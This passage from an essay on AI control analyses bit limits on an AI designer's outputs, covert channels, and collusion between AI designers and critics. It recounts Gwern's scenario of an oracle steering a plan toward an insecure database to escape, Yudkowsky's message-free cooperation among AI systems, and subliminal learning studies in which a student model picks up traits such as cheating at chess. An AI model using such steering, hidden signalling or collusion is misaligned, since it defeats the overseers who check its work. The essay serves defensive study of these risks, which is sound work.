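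Overseers can also withhold confidential information from the designer. The customer in Lampson's example had to give the service her confidential data, but a designer needs only the load, the weight limit and the bolt holes to design a bracket. If the designer never learns anything about the customer's finances, it can't reveal them, however many bits the bracket can carry. But the designer could still send information about itself, such as a signal to another AI system that now is the time to act.

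### What a limit on bits guarantees about harm

A limit on bits does provide one general guarantee about harm, and it holds even for a strategic sender. Let $s$ be the designer's hidden state, and let $x$ be the design, which is one of $M$ possibilities including refusal. The receiver sees $x$ and takes an action $a(x)$, which does harm $L(s,a(x))$. Assume that harm is never negative. Then the expected harm is

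$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_x p(x\mid s)\,L(s,a(x)) \le \sum_x\sum_s p(s)\,L(s,a(x)) \le M H_0.$$

Here $H_0$ is the most harm the receiver could expect to do without seeing the design. The first step replaces each probability $p(x\mid s)$ with 1, which cannot lower the total. In the second step, each of the $M$ inner sums is the expected harm from taking a fixed action without any message, so none can exceed $H_0$.

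A choice among $2^k$ designs can therefore multiply the harm the receiver could expect to do by at most $2^k$, so one bit can at most double it. This bound holds for any code and any kind of harm, so it covers a designer that picks the most damaging fact. It gives strong protection for a secret that is hard to guess, such as a PIN.

The guarantee is much weaker for the customer's solvency. Her supplier could stop deliveries without any message, so $H_0$ is already large and the message adds nothing to the harm the supplier *could* do. But without the message, the supplier would probably keep delivering, because it would not want to lose a customer who could pay. One bit can therefore cause a harm that was already possible without it.

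The bit may also unlock an ability that the receiver already had. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) concludes that a single bit of information can give somebody "arbitrarily many" bits of control over the world. Its example uses a rule that depends on whether the first part of an action matches what the person has observed.

Similarly, a control panel could have 101 switches, with the last 100 working only if the first matches a hidden coin toss. An operator who guesses the toss gains control half the time, while one who has seen it always does. That one bit of information only doubles the chance of success, but success gives the operator 100 bits of control, and a larger panel would give more.

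### A choice between two databases

Harm that needs no receiver raises the same question about what would happen without the designer's influence. Fischer's random filter relies on dangerous designs being rare, and the writer Gwern challenged that assumption for computer systems in the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*.

In Gwern's story, someone asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan is to rent cloud computers, run software that predicts protein structures, and store the results in databases. The person requests the plan dozens of times, studies every version and finds nothing suspicious. But none of the versions includes changing the databases' default passwords. Strangers find the databases within hours, and by the next day people are sharing copies of the oracle online. The oracle left out a precaution that nobody had requested, but it had no plan to escape.

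Fischer replied that his method is still very useful if it removes deliberate sabotage, because the overseers then only have to defend against accidents and human hackers. They could then keep the oracle's computer off the internet and run the plan on a different machine. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet and that commercial and political incentives would keep pushing them to take such risks. Fischer agreed and said his proposal did not address this wider problem.

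Gwern then considered an oracle that can make exactly one choice without anybody noticing. The plan needs a database, and either MongoDB or PostgreSQL would be a respectable choice. In Gwern's account, MongoDB's developers often blamed users for security problems and shipped it with default passwords, while PostgreSQL's developers had fixed such problems in the 1990s. The oracle therefore always picks MongoDB, truthfully explaining that MongoDB is flexible and that PostgreSQL has drawbacks. The reviewers approve the plan, and the oracle is almost certain to escape.

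Another commenter objected that Gwern had let the oracle choose an important bit rather than a random one. Two random plans might both use PostgreSQL and differ only in how they name their files. The commenter concluded that reliably getting MongoDB would take far more than one bit of choice.

Whether this is right depends on how common MongoDB is among acceptable plans. If a share $p$ of acceptable designs is dangerous and the designer picks from $n$ random ones, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

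$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Designs to choose from | Designer's choice | One in a billion dangerous | 1% dangerous | 50% dangerous | 90% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in a billion | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 in a billion | 2% | 75% | 99% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 8 in a billion | 7.7% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 in a million | 99.997% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If half of the acceptable plans use MongoDB, an oracle choosing between two random plans can pick MongoDB 75% of the time. With eight plans, a choice that takes three bits, it almost always can. If only one plan in 1,000 used MongoDB, the oracle would need about 4,600 plans, or about 12 bits, to have a 99% chance of being able to pick it. The objection is therefore strong for rare dangers and fairly weak for common ones.

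Gwern also argued that even slight steering can greatly increase the risk of failure when ordinary designs are often unsafe. The table supports this up to a point. If a fraction $p$ of designs are dangerous, choosing between two random designs instead of accepting one raises the risk by $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 25 percentage points, when half the designs are dangerous. If 90% are dangerous, the increase is only 9 points, because an honest designer would usually produce a dangerous design anyway. In that case, better acceptance criteria would help much more than a tighter limit on bits. For example, requiring every plan to set new passwords would rule out the disaster in Gwern's first story.

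Better criteria don't help against dangers that nobody knows about. Another commenter compared this to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. Watt would confirm that it produced steam and have no reason to test for anything else.

Overseers can also leave the important bit open by accident. If they fix every part of a plan except the database and let the designer choose that, the designer has the choice that Gwern described. Counting the accepted plans would give one bit, the same as for a choice between two random plans. If the overseers can name a choice, they can make it themselves or toss a coin, although the coin would still select MongoDB half the time.

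### Setting a bit budget

Governments have set limits on leaked bits before. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria for computers that handled classified or sensitive information. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a covert channel high-capacity if it carries more than 100 bits per second. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it.

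The guideline accepts channels of less than one bit per second in most settings, because removing them could be very costly. It also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that may carry more than one bit every ten seconds, so administrators can detect serious leaks. For approved designs, such records might not help much, because a radius that carries a message looks the same as one that does not.

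*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) shows that reducing a channel's capacity can make a system much slower. It describes a database that changes an entry only if every user with a copy approves. One user could signal to another by approving or vetoing a change, and the system could hide the signal among random vetoes. With 15 users who each veto 20% of changes at random, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.03. But a change then takes 28 attempts on average when nobody is signaling.

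Dalrymple suggested that two bits a day might be acceptable, a limit 43,200 times stricter than one bit per second. The Defense Department mainly wanted to keep secrets from leaking out of a computer, whereas Dalrymple wanted to prevent an AI system from influencing the world through hidden messages to people, insecure computer systems or laboratories that make genetic material. He did not derive his figure from an estimate of harm.

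The time needed to leak something at each rate shows what these budgets could protect:

| Rate | Yes-or-no fact | 128-bit encryption key | Two-megabyte design file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 1.9 days |
| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 2 minutes | 6 months |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 5 years |
| 2 bits per day | 12 hours | 64 days | 22,000 years |

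A limit of one bit per second gives reasonable protection to a large file that will be out of date in a month, but almost none to an encryption key. A limit of two bits a day would protect a key that the company replaces every week. No rate in the table protects a yes-or-no fact for even a day.

A limit on the average rate can also miss a short message entirely. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and whose later bits each take twice as long as the one before, so its long-run capacity is zero. Yet a sender can transmit four bits without error in 15 units of time. Likewise, a customer who orders one bracket and never returns has a long-run rate of zero bits a day, but that bracket might carry 216 bits.

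Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a message the overseers will tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurately the receiver may read it. In the example of the customer's solvency, the overseers might require that no one can learn the answer with more than 55% accuracy within a month. This would rule out the channel that carries only 0.01 bits, since its receiver is right 56% of the time.

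Overseers could also work backwards from the risk they will accept. If a share $p$ of the reference distribution is dangerous and they will accept a risk of $r$, a per-design limit of $k$ bits is low enough when

$$k \le \log_2\frac{r}{p}.$$

If one accepted design in 1,000 is dangerous and the acceptable risk is one in a million, the formula gives a negative number, which means even a random draw from the accepted designs is too risky. The overseers would then need better tests before a bit budget could help.

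The same calculation works for a message about a secret that is hard to guess. If someone gets one attempt at a random 40-bit password and the overseers accept a one-in-a-million risk of a correct guess, they could let through about 20 bits. But the customer's supplier doesn't need to guess a secret to harm her, because it could ruin her by stopping deliveries whether or not it knew about her finances. No positive budget gives a useful limit on that harm, so the overseers would do better to keep her accounts away from the designer.

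## Repeated designs and cooperation between designers

A workshop that orders a bracket every week gives the designer 52 chances a year to send information or steer events. Each bracket can build on the ones before it, and several AI systems may share the work of designing and checking. Overseers therefore need to know how the limits on single designs combine.

### Adding up a year of designs

Let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the designs in the order the designer submits them, and let $S$ be its hidden state. The *chain rule* for mutual information divides the total among the designs:

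$$I(S;X_1,\dots,X_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(S;X_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is what one design reveals to a receiver who has already seen all the earlier ones. If the tests never accept more than $M_t$ designs at step $t$, whatever came before, that term is at most $\log_2 M_t$. The whole series can therefore carry at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 M_t \text{ bits}.$$

This holds whether the designer plans the series in advance or chooses each bracket in response to the previous ones. Tailor states the same result for AI agents that adapt each message to those already on the record.

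Dalrymple suggested a budget of two bits a day, which comes to 730 bits a year, or about 91 characters of text at 8 bits each. Ten designers with separate budgets of this size could together send 7,300 bits a year, so overseers should set one budget for all the designers whose work a receiver might see. Whether unused bits expire also matters, because a daily limit of two bits rules out a 216-bit message in a single bracket, while an annual limit of 730 bits would allow three such messages.

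The limits add up only if overseers measure what each design reveals to someone who has seen the earlier ones. Suppose a designer tosses a fair coin to choose between a 3 mm and a 4 mm corner radius for its first bracket. For the second, it repeats the first radius if the customer is solvent and switches if she is not. A receiver who sees only one bracket learns nothing about her solvency, because both radii are equally likely either way, but a receiver who sees both learns whether she is solvent. Adding up separate measurements would therefore give zero bits, although the true total is one. Counting the possible designs avoids this mistake, since two brackets with two possible radii each have a combined limit of two bits.

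The sum can also be higher than the true total. If a designer sends the same yes-or-no fact every day for a year, the 365 brackets together reveal at most one bit. However, repetition makes a noisy message more reliable. At 0.01 bits per bracket, a receiver who sees only one bracket is right about 56% of the time, but a receiver who sees 365 with independent noise and goes with the majority is right about 99% of the time. Overseers could have predicted this from the sum, because 365 brackets at 0.01 bits each can carry up to 3.65 bits, more than the one bit a yes-or-no fact needs.

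The risk of physical danger can also add up over repeated orders. Suppose a per-design limit of 10 bits stops the designer from making any bracket more than 1,024 times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, whatever the designer submitted before. If one bracket in $2^{30}$ is dangerous under the reference distribution, the chance of at least one dangerous bracket in a year of weekly orders is at most $52 \times 2^{-20}$, or about one in 20,000.

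Now suppose the danger comes from pairs, such as two brackets that are safe separately but shake each other loose when they hold the same pump. The designer can make any pair up to $1{,}024^2 = 2^{20}$ times more likely. If one pair in $2^{30}$ is dangerous under the reference, the bound for a single pair is $2^{-10}$, or about one in 1,000. A year's 52 brackets form 1,326 possible pairs. If any two of them might end up on the same pump, the bounds for all the pairs add up to more than 1, so the total provides no guarantee.

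### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same difficulty with two low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose overseers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle can give only 32 answers, so the overseers could inspect all 64 in advance. But they will read the two halves together, and some of the 1,024 combinations might be dangerous even if every half is harmless. With ten oracles, there would be 320 answers to inspect but about a million billion combinations.

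If the overseers can't judge the first half of a dangerous message until they have the second, each oracle has a reason to supply its half. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model, reading the whole message leads people to release the oracles, which then collect far more reward than they would get for honest answers.

Their remedy is for the overseers to run the first oracle, check that its 5 bits are half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down before doing the same with the second. By the time the overseers combine the halves, neither oracle has any reward left to gain.

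If the question has a single correct answer, only one of the 32 possible first halves is correct, so the check also prevents an oracle that has to pass it from choosing its answer. This part of the protection doesn't depend on the oracle's goals, although an oracle can still signal by failing the check.

Two designers could divide the bracket in a similar way, with one designing the left half and the other the right. A load test of the finished bracket needs both halves, so to test the left half before ordering the right, the engineers would first have to specify the forces at the joint. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise recommend questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

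However, many left halves might pass. If eight versions of each half are acceptable, the two designers together still have 6 bits of choice after all the checks. The remedy then depends on the designers caring only about their rewards. A designer that also wanted something else could pass its test with a half that contributes to a harmful combination. Overseers who suspect this have to count combinations, or remove the choice with a normal form or a fixed ranking.

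### What makes collusion fragile

Overseers may also use AI systems to check designs, but an untrusted checker may cooperate with the designer it checks. This is a central concern in research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

Drexler argues that people can arrange matters so that such collusion usually fails. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. Suppose a designer proposes each bracket, AI critics look for faults, and AI testers choose which loads to simulate. The conditions might apply to them as follows:

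| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | With a designer, critics and testers |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part | Several critics and testers examine every bracket |
| Partial cooperation is enough | One defector can spoil it | Any critic or tester can stop a bracket by showing a real fault |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | They come from different training runs, and critics earn rewards for finding faults |
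| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only along a few limited paths | Critics see the bracket in normal form, and testers see only the bracket and a list of suspected faults |
| They decide repeatedly and can observe each other's actions | Each decides once and observes little | No system remembers earlier jobs or learns what the others did |
| They all know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge | The designer does not know which critics and testers will examine its bracket |

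Part of Drexler's argument is that engineers would want most of these arrangements anyway. Competing proposals tend to produce better designs, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Limiting communication avoids unwanted dependencies between parts of a system. Applying a fixed model to one problem after another gives stable results and means the model treats each problem as new. Drexler concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them. He supports this with elementary game theory but offers no proof or experiment.

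How much extra critics help depends heavily on how different they are. Suppose each critic would report a certain dangerous fault half of the time. If they decide independently, five critics all fail to report it about 3% of the time, and 20 critics about one time in a million. Twenty copies that always reach the same decision fail to report it half of the time, the same as one critic.

A rule that lets any critic stop a bracket will also reject sound ones. If each of 20 independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound brackets, the rule will reject 64% of them, so the overseers should ask for a fault they can confirm, such as a load under which the bracket bends. Critics can also pass information through their verdicts. Twenty verdicts can carry up to 20 bits to anyone who sees them all, while a single published decision to accept or reject carries at most one.

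A testing machine that follows a fixed program can replace an AI tester for some tests, and it can't cooperate with the designer because it has no aims. Collusion is still a concern with the system that decides which tests to run, but for routine jobs engineers can avoid it by fixing the list of tests in advance.

The conditions on communication may be hard to enforce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages.

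Overseers can also connect the systems by accident. In a comment on *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple warns that a powerful internal model that looks for patterns across many conversations, keeps long-term memories and can intervene in individual conversations would make it easier for AI systems to carry out a coordinated scheme. A company would create a similar link if it used one AI manager to read every bracket and brief every critic. Dalrymple suggests combining the internal model with methods that protect the privacy of individual conversations. The participant who had proposed the model replied that a person would decide, in general terms, how to handle each recurring problem before the answer went back to the separate systems.

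### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky doubts that such arrangements would hold against systems much more capable than people. In a discussion with Drexler, he argued that if 20 such systems could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it would be hubris to expect them to choose betrayal. They might find a strategy their overseers had not considered.

He sketched a form of cooperation that needs no messages. Each system considers the range of systems that might be in the other positions, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. A critic could therefore cooperate by overlooking a fault without receiving any signal from the designer. Limits on what the designer can send would not prevent this, but they would still limit what the designer could tell the critic about this particular bracket.

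Another participant saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans retire every system they catch deceiving them, one honest system out of 20 could expose the others and be the only survivor. Each would then have a reason to defect first. Yudkowsky's conditional strategy is an answer to this, but it works only if the systems can predict each other well. Drexler's conditions on diversity and shared knowledge would make those predictions harder, so much of the disagreement is over how much a capable system could infer about the others on its own.

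One might hope to prevent cooperation by giving the systems opposite goals. Suppose two AI systems can win a prize only by working together against their overseers, after which a fair coin decides which of them keeps it. If each values the prize at 1 and everything else at 0, cooperation is worth

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12$$

to each system, while refusing is worth nothing. They would cooperate even though each wants the prize for itself. They would have no reason to cooperate if each disliked the other's winning as much as it valued its own, since the expected value would then be $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0$.

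Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought present training methods give people far too little control to produce such a pair. Rewarding a critic for every fault it finds sets it against the designer only over that reward, not over anything else the two may have come to want.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about clever entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he conceded that some possible group of 20 superintelligent systems would contain a defector. He also thought people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but questioned whether those systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks and resources can still excel at engineering design, planning and looking for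 weaknesses.

This is a fairly large area of agreement if the aim is only to get a sound bracket. A bracket designer does not have to protect the world from anything, and modest general ability may be enough. Yudkowsky also considered it safer to build one system that thinks only about an engineering problem than several that watch each other for deception, because the watchers have to reason about other minds. A bracket designer trained mainly on mechanics might come close to being a system that thinks only about engineering, as could a critic that looks only for structural faults, but not a critic that looks for signs of deceit.

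Dalrymple took an intermediate position in the discussion of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of his research plan that he now calls largely outdated. He found Drexler's arguments convincing but thought they depended on careful design and large ensembles. He agreed with Yudkowsky that for two systems with few constraints, such as a pair debating each other, the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as they become more capable. A single designer with a single critic is close to the arrangement he trusted least. Adding critics helps only if they differ from each other, as the example of the 20 copies shows.

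Dalrymple also relies on methods that need little trust in the AI systems involved. A solver may have to search an enormous number of brackets, and an AI system can suggest where to look next. Good suggestions speed up the search, but a correctly written solver won't accept a bracket that fails the tests, however bad the suggestions are. Dalrymple considers this a poor channel for AI systems to coordinate through or to gain power. The channel is weakest when the solver must return the first valid bracket in a fixed ranking, because the suggestions then can't change which bracket it returns. If the solver may return any valid bracket, the suggestions can influence which one it finds. In both cases, they affect how long the search takes.

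### Traits that pass through training data

AI systems can also become more alike without planning to. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one language model acquires a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

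In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, an openly available Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. A filter had ensured that the lists contained only numbers. But it checked only the form of each answer, so the numbers themselves could still vary, much as the corner radius can vary among parts that pass the same load test.

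Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed when teacher and student came from the same base model, the model that developers train further to make specialised versions. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls did not pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, in small steps. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, steps that make its number lists more like the teacher's also tend to move its weights in general towards the teacher's, including the weights that affect its favourite animal.

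Later work shows that a shared base model helps but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students that learned from teachers without the preference. They counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
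|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these effects were larger than chance would explain. They were usually small between different models, but two Pythia models that differed in both respects still showed an increase of 61 points. Most of the detailed experiments used small models. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

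The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished output. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and teachers from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. An archive of finished brackets contains no such probabilities, so the experiments with number lists are more comparable to approved designs.

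Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When they removed the standing instruction at the start of each conversation before questioning the student, its mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find it in a small Pythia model after training all the weights, so LoRA does not seem to be essential.

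The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number lists, answered 23.5% of such questions in French and none of those with men's names. The team also steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. The French and chess students learned from their teachers' probabilities as well as the numbers, which probably strengthened the effect.

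Checking a student only for its teacher's exact trait may miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student can acquire a stronger preference for a related colour than for its teacher's favourite.

The main risk is that overseers might train later designers or critics on an archive of approved brackets. If the first designer has an unwanted tendency, a critic trained on its work could acquire some of it and become less likely to object. The critic would also become more like the designer, which would make collusion between them less fragile. This could happen without a shared codebook or any intention to cooperate. These experiments used text and numbers, so they show that such transfer is possible in principle but not how strong it would be with machine parts. Using critics built on a different base model and keeping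 the designer's work out of their training data should reduce the risk.

A normal form might also help, depending on where the trait lies in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports Schrodi and colleagues' finding that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different things. Hiding those positions from the student removed most of the effect. Shuffling the teacher's numbers also greatly weakened the transfer, which suggests that their order mattered.

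Tang and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the lists with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Sorting a bracket's surfaces would similarly remove the information in their order, but it would not remove a designer's habit of choosing 3 mm corners more often than 4 mm ones. Rounding the radii could remove that habit if it made them all the same.

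A bit budget also limits this route. By the data-processing inequality, training on the archive can't give a student more information about the designer's hidden traits than the archived designs contain. A year of brackets at two bits a day could therefore pass on at most 730 bits about those traits, compared with nearly 10 bits for a single freely chosen three-digit number in the experiments. But a trait such as a tendency to overlook one kind of fault might take only a few bits to specify, so the budget makes this transfer harder but doesn't rule it out.
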